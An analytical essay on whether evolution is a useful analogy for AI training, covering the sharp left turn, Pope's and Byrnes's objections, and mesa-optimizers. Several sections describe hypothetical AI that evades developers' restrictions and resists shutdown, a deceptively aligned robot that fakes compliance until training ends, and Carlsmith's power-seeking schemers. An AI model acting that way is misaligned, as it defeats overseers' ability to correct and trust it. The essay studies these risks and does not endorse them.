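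Another objection is that evolution can't want anything, so humans can't have disappointed it. Soares agreed that evolution has no wishes but thought this made matters worse, because a powerful AI might look at humanity's confused and conflicting preferences and likewise decide that there was no clear wish to respect. That point is about how an AI might regard us, so it doesn't answer the objection. The better reply is that the analogy requires only that our ancestors' genes spread because of their effects on fitness, and that we don't aim at fitness.

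### The sharp left turn

The sharp left turn adds a prediction about timing to this argument about goals. Soares built on two points in *AGI Ruin* that together make the following argument.

1. Almost every task rewards accurate beliefs and good planning, so training on many tasks teaches the same general skills.
2. The world exposes mistakes in those skills wherever a system makes them.
3. Nothing comparable exposes a goal that agrees with the training objective on the training cases and departs from it elsewhere.
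4. So when a system's abilities start to work far outside its training, its goals may no longer match what its developers intended.
5. The system then also has reasons to get round its developers' restrictions, because being shut down would interfere with almost any goal.

Yudkowsky sums up the difference between beliefs and goals by saying that "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs. A system that overestimates the strength of steel will make bad predictions about bridges, cranes and ships, and each bad prediction gives gradient descent an error to reduce. But as with the red doors in the maze, a system that wants users to be better off and one that wants them to press a thumbs-up button can get the same score throughout training. Training then has no error to correct in either. More abstractly, Yudkowsky says there is roughly one right answer to the question of what the world is like, but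 no limit to the number of goals a system could consistently hold.

Soares describes general ability as an "attractor well", a state that many different kinds of training lead towards. The system's goal is a free parameter, and no similar well draws it towards what the developers want.

Soares illustrates this with an invented company called OpenMind. Its staff train a system in many games and simulations to pursue objectives described in English. They train it to let certain characters remove it from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral dilemmas well. Everything works, and they conclude that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities improve sharply. It keeps what it learned about not fooling itself, because accuracy is useful everywhere, but it loses its willingness to be shut down, because shutdown would now prevent it from achieving its goals. Yudkowsky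 compares instilling that willingness to teaching a system the general rules of arithmetic and then asking it to believe that 222 + 222 = 555.

Soares and Yudkowsky use humans as evidence for two parts of this account. Soares points out that our species caused sudden jumps in measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Yudkowsky uses humans to argue that the trouble comes late. He estimates that farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year expansion of modern humans, and that even then pursuing our goals still served our fitness, so someone watching the first four-fifths of the process would have seen nothing wrong. Humans also made the jump without redesigning their own brains, which is why Soares denies that the sharp left turn depends on AI systems rewriting themselves.

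In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope objects that the human jump in ability had causes specific to evolution. The argument could still hold if its third step is right, because even a gradual gain in ability would eventually take a system beyond the cases in which anyone had checked its goals.

But the third step is weaker for AI than for humans. Developers, unlike natural selection, can invent situations where helping users and pleasing them require different behaviour, and train on those. Soares concedes that humans who can foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection had, but says the current proposals don't look hopeful to him. That is a judgement about particular proposals, and human evolution can't support it. As Ngo replied to Soares, any successful method of alignment will exploit some difference between AI training and evolution,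 so pointing to humans doesn't help tell good methods from bad ones.

Ngo also questioned the link between ability and resistance. Soares's argument requires systems to become coherent in pursuing goals, including avoiding shutdown, at about the time they become very good at science. Both skills may rest on the same underlying logic. But Ngo compares the inference to that of someone before the industrial revolution who learns that matter and energy are equivalent, and predicts that people who can harness enormous amounts of energy will soon make enormous amounts of matter. The equivalence is real, but making even a little matter takes a vast amount of energy. If the two skills are similarly far apart, developers might have superhuman scientific help long before they have a system that resists shutdown. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out the opposite case to Soares's, that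 alignment generalises farther than capabilities, and traces part of the disagreement to whether people imagine an AI working autonomously or under supervision.

### Which evidence would count against the view

Soares raised the worry about falsifiability himself. He wrote in 2022 that a language model's skill at answering moral questions was not much evidence about alignment either way. He compared this to chimps, which learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do. He saw no reason to expect that chimps made more intelligent would be more willing than squirrels made more intelligent to give up hunger and eat only for the sake of fitness. He said a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain ability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He didn't name the thresholds, but said he hoped he would recognize them.

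Greenberg asked Soares in 2025 whether the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-5 showed that control was getting better. Soares replied that one theory of ancient humans is that they cared about reproduction, and another is that they cared about things that go along with it. Both theories predict that they would have more children as they got smarter, so seeing this happen doesn't help you choose between them. He argued that good behaviour from current models is likewise no evidence either way, and that the strange failures are the informative cases.

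This is correct if both theories predict good behaviour with equal confidence, but they might not. Developers have tried many ways of correcting bad behaviour, and if models had odd, deep-seated drives, you would expect more of those attempts to fail or produce new problems. Soares says this happened when Elon Musk's company retrained its chatbot Grok to be less "woke" and Grok began to call itself Hitler. But if that failure is evidence for his theory, successful corrections must be at least weak evidence against it.

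### Proof, counterexample or illustration

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares treats evolution as proof that AI systems will have the wrong goals. *AGI Ruin* uses it as a counterexample to the assumption that training instils its objective perfectly, but Yudkowsky adds that there are "deep theoretical reasons" to expect the same result again. His broader pessimism needs those reasons, because a developer who plans to test a system, find its faults and retrain it isn't making that assumption. In *The Problem*, the human case only "illustrates" the claim. In the 2025 interview, Soares called it "empirical evidence" that agrees with theory, and said that natural selection differs from gradient descent.

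The book has a reputation for relying on the analogy more heavily than that. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a critical essay, calls the analogy the book's primary argument that alignment methods based on gradient descent are doomed. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that any method of growing a superintelligence is likely to run into trouble, including methods with "no direct parallel in biology". If so, they could reach the same conclusion without the analogy.

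Yudkowsky and Soares also use the differences between evolution and gradient descent to argue for more pessimism. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that humans became capable of real friendship partly because natural selection had to fit everything into a small genome, and a few genes for being a true friend were simpler than a complete guide to when one can safely pretend. They argue that gradient descent has less need for this shortcut because it can store vast numbers of conversational patterns. They doubt that even rerunning evolution from the jellyfish onwards would produce the same values.

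Yudkowsky and Soares's account of our taste for sugar also relied on how hard it is for genes to encode a complicated concept such as nutrition. If gradient descent has much more room, there is less reason to expect it to produce true friends, but also less reason to expect it to settle on crude proxies. The remaining case for proxies rests on the order of learning and on the fact that training rewards only behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares advise using biological analogies with care and keeping them specific and narrow.

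In 2026, *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argued that direct evidence about trained models, even if it is poor, now outweighs any broad comparison with evolution. One commenter defended the evolution argument by restating it without biology: if you adjust a very complicated system until it scores well, you don't learn how it achieves the score, so you can't confidently predict what it will do in new situations. On this reading, evolution is one piece of evidence for the general claim, perhaps the central one.

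The two sides therefore disagree about what we can learn from present models. If Soares is right that these models' good behaviour fits both theories equally well, the human example remains important because it is still the only one of what happens when a system becomes vastly more capable than it was during training. If experiments on present models can distinguish between the two theories, the human example becomes less important with each experiment.

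## The view that evolution is the wrong comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares treat gradient descent as the counterpart of natural selection. Other researchers think its counterpart is within-lifetime learning, in which experience changes an individual's brain but not its genes. A child learns to talk, ride a bicycle and dislike bullies this way. On this view, natural selection corresponds to an earlier step, such as engineers writing the training code, and the history of our species is a poor guide to what a trained network will do.

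### The genome as training code

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, made this case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The analogy that Byrnes rejects has three parts:

1. Engineers run an automated search, which he calls the outer algorithm, and it finds an inner algorithm, as evolution found the human brain.
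2. The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so the engineers don't understand what it has found.
3. The inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the outer one. People who face a hard question don't have children and hope that a descendant will know the answer.

Byrnes expects AGI to fit any two of these but not all three. He prefers a different mapping:

| Humans | AI systems |
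|---|---|
| Genome | The code that engineers write to train and run a network |
| Within-lifetime learning | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained network behaves |
| Natural selection | The engineers, perhaps with an automated search over a few settings |

Part of the argument is historical. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't breed generations of flying machines and keep the best. Likewise, people wrote every well-known learning algorithm by hand. Byrnes also explains why engineers use automated search to build an image classifier but not a learning algorithm. A classifier takes little compute to run, so a search can test it millions of times, and it's too complicated to write by hand because it has to recognise, for example, trucks of every shape and colour. A learning algorithm rests on a few simple principles and can take weeks to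 run on a supercomputer. If each trial took that long, engineers would look at the result and fix the code rather than wait for a blind search to take its next step.

The sizes of the genome and the brain also support this view. The genome is tiny compared with the neocortex, which has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Byrnes admits that counting synapses doesn't tell you how much information a brain stores, but he thinks that even under very cautious assumptions, almost all of an adult's knowledge comes from experience.

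None of this by itself makes AI look safer. Byrnes wrote in 2021 that he had no idea which route to AGI would be easier to make safe, and that both involve very difficult inner alignment problems.

### What a genome can specify

Alex Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) gives a reason to think that selection couldn't have set our goals directly. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. The network will form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody knows beforehand where in the network it will be or what form it will take, so nobody can write code in advance that finds it and attaches a reward to it.

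Turner argues that the genome has the same problem with the brain. The cortex, where our learned concepts probably are, probably starts out roughly random, and genes can't specify that the concept of death should be frightening if that concept has no fixed location. The genome might get around this if concepts ended up in roughly the same relative places in everyone, but people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit tied to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would miss that concept in blind people, who would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to provide. Turner concludes that no such circuit explains why people care about each other.

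The genome can wire circuits to the senses because nerve cells in the retina and the tongue are in predictable places. For example, it could build a circuit that responds to cute faces and triggers a reward. Turner thinks that our more abstract values, such as concern for family or status, develop from simple circuits like this through learning.

He sets out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true. The genome may locate learned concepts by a method that AI developers could copy, it may do so by a method they can't copy, or it may be unable to locate most of the interesting ones, which is what he believes. He first put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events at 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after talking to Ngo, and then lowered it to 3 percent.

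Those figures look too low. A reviewer of the essay pointed out that brains had circuits for fear and hunger long before they had a large cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily signals those circuits produce. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the old fear response, so the genome has some influence over the concept of danger without specifying where the brain stores it. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but said he knew of no evidence that this mechanism gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

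Even a weaker version of his claim matters for the comparison with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares explained our taste for sugar by the order of learning, since our ancestors had to eat before they could understand nutrition. Turner adds that even once they understood it, the genome had no easy way to attach a drive to the idea. Gradient descent doesn't have this difficulty, because it changes the same parameters that hold the network's concepts and strengthens whichever concepts helped to produce a good output. But if two concepts helped equally, as "door" and "red thing" did in the maze, nothing makes it favour the one the developers meant. So Turner's argument removes one explanation of why training might leave a system with proxies, but it doesn't remove the explanation that training can fail to distinguish between concepts that work equally well.

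### Pope's explanation of the human jump

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope used the same change of level to argue against the sharp left turn, Soares's prediction of a burst of AI ability that alignment doesn't survive. Pope explains the burst of human ability as follows.

1. Natural selection searches over learning procedures. A genome builds a brain that can learn, and each generation slightly changes the mix of genomes.
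2. Each brain starts learning from scratch and continues for a lifetime.
3. When the animal dies, everything it learned is lost. Only the change in genes carries over.
4. Human culture allowed people to pass part of what they had learned to the next generation.
5. Learning had always been much faster than selection. Now its results could build up, and human abilities began to grow at the speed of learning.

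Pope gives a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates while selection makes one. Suppose that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the culture. Then

$$\frac{1.2\times10^{9}}{10^{4}}\approx 10^{5}$$

so culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The calculation treats one update to a brain as equal in value to one generation of selection, which is a guess, though Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably worth more. The gap is so wide that the exact figure hardly matters.

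This account doesn't require a sudden improvement in brains. Our ancestors' brains could have improved smoothly for a long time with little visible effect, because what each individual learned was lost when they died.

Gradient descent updates the learner itself, and each step starts from where the last one finished. Nobody trains millions of networks for a lifetime each, deletes them and then makes one small change to the training code. Developers do search over training procedures, but Pope says they use little computing power for this because one large training run is a better use of it. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. In one research method with nested learning loops, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, which is far below a ratio of a billion.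 Later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner loop.

Developers do discard something. They usually train each new model from random parameters, so the computation that went into the old one is lost. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times more computing power than the one before, so reusing the old training wouldn't help much. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, then perfect reuse of every earlier run would add only

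$$\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{1000}+\dots=\frac{1}{9}$$

of the new run's computation, or about 11 percent.

Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind humanity's sharp left turn, and if that mechanism doesn't apply to AI development, then there is "no reason to reference evolution at all when forecasting AI development rates". He means this to rule out using evolution even as an illustration. That goes too far, because an illustration can be useful even though it carries no weight as evidence. As a rule about evidence, the conditional is sound, so the dispute is over whether its two conditions hold.

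Pope illustrates this with an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company fit armed landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers also have to worry about cars catching fire, but they can learn nothing about fuel tanks from EVO-Inc. If they applied its safety lessons, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels.

Pope thinks developers could reproduce the human jump only by building an inner optimiser whose objective had nothing to do with human values, giving it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. In the human case, he uses "inner optimiser" to mean the brain's learning process, whereas in Hubinger and colleagues' sense the inner optimiser would be closer to the adult person.

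Pope also denies that ancient and modern humans show what happens when a system leaves its training environment. The brain of a woman who grows up in Tokyo learned in the city from the start, not on the savannah. On this account, ancient and modern people are two training runs of the same code on different data, so we should expect them to behave differently. The correction is fair but not very comforting. As Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) points out in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, it implies that a system's goals depend on the details of its data and training conditions, and developers keep changing both.

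### How well we understand the human jump

In an October 2023 reply to Pope, the researcher Jan Kulveit disputed the condition that we understand why humans pulled ahead. He argued that animals have many ways to pass things on besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on useful microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have nerve cells that fire both when they perform an action and when they watch another animal do it, and these make up about 10 percent of the cells in some parts of the cortex. If passing on what you have learned brings large benefits for little effort, and monkeys already had equipment that looks suited to it, why didn't they make more use of it?

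Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of culture as a second evolutionary process, in which ideas are copied from brain to brain. Once the average idea reaches more than one new person, ideas can spread and improve much faster than genes. This process then led to the use of fire, language and trade. He imagines a fantasy world in which reciting a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. Our ancestors there could always have passed the string on, but nobody had stumbled on it. Such a world is much more prone to sudden jumps than one in which the ability to pass things on widens gradually.

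He also warns against inferring the cause of the jump from the traits of modern humans. Our genes have had some ten thousand generations to adapt to culture, so our children's great capacity to absorb knowledge may be a result of the jump rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are unusually harmless compared with wolves, but that doesn't mean their ancestors became dogs because they were unusually harmless.

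Pope's account is compatible with beavers inheriting dams. Inheriting a dam doesn't lead a beaver to build a better one, so the loss at death can still keep improvements from accumulating, even if some things are passed on. But this revised account doesn't explain why improvements began to accumulate in our species when they did. If brains had to cross some threshold first, then a small gain in individual ability did trigger the jump, and a similar threshold might exist for AI systems.

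Kulveit's doubts don't help Soares's argument either. If we don't know what happened, we can't use it as an analogy to predict what AI will do. Kulveit thinks the uncertainty, if anything, makes a sudden jump a little more likely.

### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz, who writes a commentary on AI, rejected Pope's claim that the human jump is no evidence at all. Mowshowitz says that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress to reach its present state, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, it would be crazy not to change our beliefs about AI. If that history would have made us less worried, the actual one should make us more worried.

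That principle of probability is correct, but the increase in worry can be tiny. Pope explains why in a reply posted under Mowshowitz's essay. Let $G$ be the claim that general features of optimisation cause sharp left turns, and let $E$ be the human sharp left turn. Both sides accept that $E$ is very likely if $G$ is true. Pope says that Soares's argument also requires $E$ to be very unlikely if $G$ is false. But Pope thinks that evolution's wasteful arrangement guaranteed a jump whether or not $G$ is true.

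Suppose you start with a probability of 0.3 for $G$, and $E$ was certain if $G$ is true. If $E$ had only a 5 percent chance without $G$, the human jump raises the probability of $G$ to about 0.9. If $E$ had a 50 percent chance without $G$, the probability rises to 0.46, and if it had a 95 percent chance, only to 0.31. Pope's conclusion therefore requires confidence in his explanation of the human jump, and anyone whom Kulveit has persuaded to doubt that explanation ends up with an intermediate probability.

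Pope called Mowshowitz's alternative history nearly impossible and said it would contradict almost all his own models of how optimisation produces ability. Mowshowitz granted in reply that if the human jump was bound to happen, people should stop citing it and argue about the mechanisms instead. He thinks they cite it because most people don't find those mechanisms obvious until they see the result.

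The two also disagree about whether AI could repeat what culture did. Pope allows that AI abilities might grow very fast if AI systems took over AI research or sought out new training data that gave them useful skills. Mowshowitz sees close parallels to both in human history, comparing AI research to working out how to teach other people, and making training data to writing textbooks for one's children. If many copies of an AI could do a human researcher's work at high speed, he sees no reason why progress wouldn't accelerate by orders of magnitude.

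Pope rates the first parallel as weak and the second as moderate. He doesn't expect either mechanism to release a stored-up advantage as large as the one culture released. He adds that fast progress alone isn't a sharp left turn, which also requires alignment to break. To argue that it won't, he lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capabilities. He expects no catastrophic interference between any method and any advance, even though the people behind the advances didn't try to avoid it. That is some evidence, but Mowshowitz points out that all of it comes from systems of similar ability, while the prediction concerns much more capable ones.

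### Learning without a teacher

Byrnes agrees with Pope about evolution but makes the most direct challenge to Pope's other condition, that the mechanism is absent from AI. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he says that knowledge grows when people generate and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope's explanation covers the passing on of ideas, which language models already do well. Byrnes thinks that selecting ideas and building on them matter at least as much.

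Byrnes asks the reader to imagine a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new data. The game-playing program AlphaZero could also improve by itself, but the rules of chess determined who had won. Human mathematicians made progress for centuries without such an external check, because they could sense whether an idea held together, and that sense improved with practice. Byrnes thinks people use the same judgement in economics, law and military strategy, so an AI that acquired it might advance in every field.

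Pope describes this kind of learning as a loop in which a model produces many outputs, a classifier scores them, and the model trains on the best. The loop works as long as the classifier can distinguish better outputs from worse ones, and the classifier may improve along with the model. But in most fields the scores eventually drift away from real quality. Chess and formal proof are exceptions because checking is easy. Pope remarks that the world would look extremely different if there were a quick and reliable test for scientific theories or military strategies.

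Byrnes replies that the speed of progress doesn't depend only on data from the world. In any science, some people make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, because they know what to measure and how to interpret the results.

Byrnes judged in January 2025 that publicly available models didn't have all three abilities to any significant degree. He noted that AI hadn't yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. Such a proof would show that AI can go well beyond what people already know, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement between Byrnes and Pope, because mathematics has plenty of problems with checkable answers to train on. Similar progress in a field without such answers would favour Byrnes.

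If the change comes, Byrnes expects it to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

### Whether a lifetime is a more hopeful comparison

An episode of the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Pope as a leading researcher behind shard theory, an approach to alignment that concentrates on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. The comparison would be encouraging if it held, because most children learn to care about other people through reward, teaching and example. But in a footnote, Pope says that within-lifetime learning isn't very informative about AI, only more informative than evolution, which he calls "a stupidly low bar".

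Billions of people have grown up, but these examples are less independent than they look. Byrnes treats the genome as the code, and all humans have nearly the same genome, so these are billions of runs of one program on different data. They show how upbringing affects people, but they are poor evidence about what happens when you change the drives, which Byrnes expects engineers to do. Engineers may copy how the cortex learns, but he thinks they will mostly ignore the rest of the brain and write their own reward function.

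Raising a child is also unlike training a language model. A child has a body that gets hungry and hurt, and it needs other people long before it can read. A language model starts by predicting an enormous amount of text written by strangers, and only then gets rewards from a grader. Pope does point to a broad likeness, since brains also learn from prediction errors and reward, but the errors and rewards are about very different things.

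Byrnes uses the lifetime comparison to argue for caution. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as a dislike of pain so that they avoid injury and a liking for sweet tastes so that they eat well. She tests them in the Africa of the time, adjusts a few settings and goes away until 2025.

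| Ev's story | AI development |
|---|---|
| Ev designs the learning algorithm and the drives | Programmers write the training code and the reward function |
| A person learns over a lifetime | An AI system trains |
| Humans run their own affairs for 100,000 years | AI systems work things out for themselves without detailed human approval |
| Ev comes back and is surprised | Programmers may be surprised too |

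On her return, Ev finds people who care intensely about tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. They have ice cream, video games and social media, which satisfy the drives she gave them more directly than anything in the original test environment did. Individuals can resist such things, as most people who could try cocaine don't want to, but Byrnes thinks cultures tend to drift towards them as their technology improves.

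The story has a designer with foresight, so the objection that evolution is blind doesn't apply. The story also doesn't depend on a single leap from no science to some science, because Byrnes is sure that Ev would be even more surprised if she came back in another 100,000 years. He doesn't say whether Ev would be disappointed. She is a fictional character, and many different goals could have led her to the same design.

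The analogy depends heavily on Ev's absence, though. Developers can watch what their systems do and correct them, which Byrnes calls a big difference. He doubts it will last once systems run autonomously, since companies will want AI that can work out things its supervisors don't know. A commenter raised another difference, that Ev had only a few crude drives to work with, whereas developers can give a language model court judgments, philosophy books, millions of personal stories and a written description of how it should behave. Byrnes answered that his warning concerns systems that learn without limit on their own, so the good behaviour of present models can't refute it. Soares said much the same about the sharp left turn. Both replies leave developers with little they could observe now that would count against the warnings.

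People hand the world over to their children without knowing what the children will want. Byrnes suggests that developers could try to build AI that deserves the same trust by giving it social and moral drives like ours. He doesn't think current training methods do this by default.

### Systems that go on learning after training

All these comparisons assume it's clear which part of an AI system does the learning. Language models make that less clear, because they can pick up a new word or rule from a prompt and use it correctly with no change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning.

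Byrnes foresaw the problem in 2021. He discussed a case in which training produces a network that already knows a lot and can keep learning by itself. He conceded that the evolution analogy might then hold, and called this the weakest part of his argument. He was sceptical of this case because the two abilities compete. If you reward a system for answering questions about a biology textbook, it can succeed by already knowing the answers, which reduces the pressure to learn from the book. This competition did not arise in evolution because a genome is too small to hold a textbook. GPT-3 had some of both abilities, but Byrnes thought that the limited amount of text it could take in at once kept it from learning indefinitely.

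Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, the text a model writes to itself while working on a problem, has revived the question. A commenter under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether this practice, with its long inner process and an outer process that rewards the result, comes close to meeting Pope's conditions for repeating the human jump. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) likewise treat each reasoning step as a level in a nested optimisation problem.

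Another commenter replied that gradient descent can update the model on the reasoning itself, while natural selection can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also doesn't start each problem from scratch, because its parameters already contain a good deal about human values. The number of inner steps per update is very different too. A model that writes 20,000 tokens before an update has taken 20,000 inner steps, and Pope's figure for a human brain is 60,000 times larger. But the same commenter expected developers to move away from readable reasoning, since human language isn't the best medium for every problem. Developers might then have only the final answer to judge, which would make training more like natural selection.

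What a model learns in context is also lost when the conversation ends, much as Pope said animals' learning was lost before culture. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat and checking whether the model still knows it. It doesn't, so although Pope is right that models keep what they learn in training, they lose most of what they work out in use.

AI systems could gain something like culture by saving notes for later sessions, or developers could provide it by training new models on what earlier ones wrote. How large a jump in capabilities this would cause depends on how much useful learning is now lost. Pope sees no untapped source of gains comparable to the one that human culture opened up, while Kulveit thinks that the way AI systems learn is obviously inefficient compared with what is possible.

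Another option is continual learning, in which a system's parameters keep changing while people use it. Byrnes thought this was the most likely case for AGI. It resembles a human brain much more than it resembles evolution, because learning and acting are no longer separate stages. It would also make tests before release less informative, because the system would keep changing afterwards in response to problems that nobody had thought to include in them.

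## The view that evolution only suggests hypotheses

Whether AI training is more like natural selection or more like a child's learning matters a great deal to anyone who treats evolution as evidence, but less to people who use evolution only to suggest hypotheses and rely on other evidence to justify them.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 report in which Hubinger and colleagues coined the word "mesa-optimizer", is the best example of evolution suggesting a hypothesis. The idea grew out of discussions about humans and evolution, in which people called an unintended inner optimiser an "optimization daemon". Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace that term, partly because it made a trained network sound like a person. They expected inner optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so they had to argue from theory and invented examples.

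One way to find out how much their argument depends on evolution is to delete every mention of evolution and see whether each step still has support.

### The argument without evolution

Hubinger and colleagues begin by asking when training would produce an inner optimiser. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a system that has learned them doesn't need to search. Chess and Go have far too many positions for a few simple rules to be enough, and the best programs of the time used a hand-written search procedure to look ahead during play. Their toy model, which has a fixed budget of optimisation, extends the point to any sufficiently varied set of tasks.

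Training also tends to favour simple solutions. A route through a maze with 1,000 left-or-right turns takes 1,000 bits to write down, whereas a general program for finding routes is short and stays the same length however long the maze is. A system might therefore learn to search even if it only ever saw one maze.

There are two reasons to doubt that training would produce a system that searches. First, gradient descent works by small steps, each of which has to improve the score, at least approximately. Half a search procedure may be useless, so training might never reach a whole one. Second, if developers penalise a system for using a lot of computation, training would tend to work out good rules in advance instead of leaving the system to search.

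Even if training produces an inner optimiser, its goal may differ from the training objective, as in the maze with red doors. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a harder case, a room where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later and the reward depends on the lamp. A system whose goal is light and a system whose goal is pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives ten seconds after the press, which shows that it comes from the lamp, but training can't use that fact to choose between two systems that behave identically.

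Developers could add situations in which the two goals call for different behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this gets exponentially harder as the intended goal gets more complicated, because the number of simpler goals to rule out grows. For example, there are about a million possible descriptions shorter than 20 bits. The problem may be less severe than this suggests, since one well-chosen situation can rule out many wrong goals at once. However, it is hard to know which situations to choose.

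They also give a reason to expect proxies early in training. A cleaning robot that wants to sweep dusty floors has to know how its movements affect dust. A robot that wants whatever its developers reward has to know that too, and also how dust affects the reward. The extra knowledge is useless until the robot can handle dust, so gradient descent will probably produce the simpler robot first. That robot may later tip its dust back onto the floor to sweep it up again. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for pessimism depends on much the same claim about the order of learning, but this argument for it doesn't use evolutionary examples. Hubinger and colleagues call the argument informal, and allow that further training might correct the goal.

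Worse, a system might learn what the training objective is without coming to want it. In their example, training rewards a robot for reaching one corner of a grid, A, but the robot wants to reach another corner, B. It makes five runs, and training can change its goal only during the first two. If it goes to B during training, it will want A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can go to B on the other three runs. A robot that cares about all five runs will therefore do what training rewards until training ends.

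Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. They say the system must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, understand that training is selecting for some objective, and expect the threat of change to eventually go away. A robot that cared only about the current run would go straight to B, and training would correct it.

The example's arithmetic also assumes that good behaviour protects the robot's goal. If the goal still has probability $q$ of changing during training, the robot can expect to reach B only $3(1-q)$ times by pretending. This is better than the one visit it could have had immediately only if $q$ is below two-thirds. Hubinger and colleagues do allow for random drift in a deceptive system's goal, and they note that looking for chances to defect takes computation, which could favour an honest system.

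### What the deletions remove

Apart from the remark about daemons, Hubinger and colleagues mention evolution in seven places.

| Mention of evolution | Its purpose | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some people choose not to have children | To show that an optimiser can have a different goal from the process that made it | The invented maze with red doors |
| Surviving on the savanna seems to have taken search | To contrast with tic-tac-toe | Chess and Go |
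| Plants follow simple fixed responses, and animals work things out | To show why varied tasks favour search | The toy model |
| DNA has to describe the brain compactly | To point out a pressure towards inner optimisers that deep learning lacks | One less reason to expect a difference |
| A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out why stubbing a toe is bad | To show that proxies save computation | The general point about computation |
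| Early humans could not perceive DNA, so they would have needed an inborn idea of it | To point out a second difference from machine learning | One less reason to expect a difference |
| Humans found out that evolution made them | To show that a system can discover what selected it | An invented stock forecaster that reads news about AI |

Every step still has some support. Two of the seven mentions are warnings that the analogy may fail, so deleting them makes the case for worry look slightly stronger.

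If evolution only suggests hypotheses, the argument that gradient descent could build a search procedure loses its only real example, which is a serious loss. Gradient descent might be unable to build a search procedure by small improvements, so it helps to know that natural selection, which also works by small improvements, did build one. This is why Hubinger and colleagues could call evolution an existence proof "to some extent". Without it, the argument describes only a possibility, and they themselves call their work "still only speculative".

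Passing the test also doesn't prove that evolution had no influence. The test covers only the stated reasons, and a reader may find those reasons convincing partly because they already have humans in mind.

Hanada's 2026 lecture notes follow the same order as the 2019 report. They explain how training could produce an inner optimiser with the wrong goal before mentioning humans as "a famous example".

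### A thought experiment about very long selection

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses evolution even more tentatively. Carlsmith calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose a system with slightly wrong goals comes to understand how training works. Gradient descent could then raise the system's reward by slightly changing its goals, either to exactly what the developers specified or to some long-term ambition that would lead it to seek reward as a means. Carlsmith asks which change would be easiest.

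He asks readers to imagine that human technology stays as it is while natural selection continues for a vastly longer time, and to consider which people would eventually dominate.

- People who value spreading their genes for its own sake.
- People who value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible.
- People with some other long-term aim, who spread their genes in order to gain power for that aim.

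The last group corresponds to schemers. Carlsmith thinks present-day humans are most like the middle group, although our goals match fitness poorly and most people could easily have more children than they do.

He then lists reasons to distrust the comparison. Two resemble the objections of Pope and Kulveit, that evolution selects genomes and not values, and that culture accumulates and spreads its own ideas. Another is that it isn't clear what in the human case would correspond to an AI's future chance to escape or take over. He suggests improving the analogy by imagining a version of evolution that selects, preferably from the start, whole brains already able to think about genetic fitness. Even so, he has no clear conviction about which group would win, and he calls the exercise an "evocative intuition pump".

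Nobody has observed humans under millions more years of selection, so the thought experiment can't be evidence in the way that contraception might be, and Carlsmith doesn't treat it as evidence. He turns to what he calls the actual argument, and asks whether gradient descent could turn a system into a schemer at all if every small step towards scheming had to raise the reward. When he returns to humans, he finds a consideration on each side. People quite readily turn modest, short-term values into ambitious long-term ones, which suggests that schemers are easy to reach. But people also already value children and family, so it wouldn't take much to make them want as many children as possible, which suggests that goals close to the training objective are easy to reach too.

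### Evolution as a source of remedies

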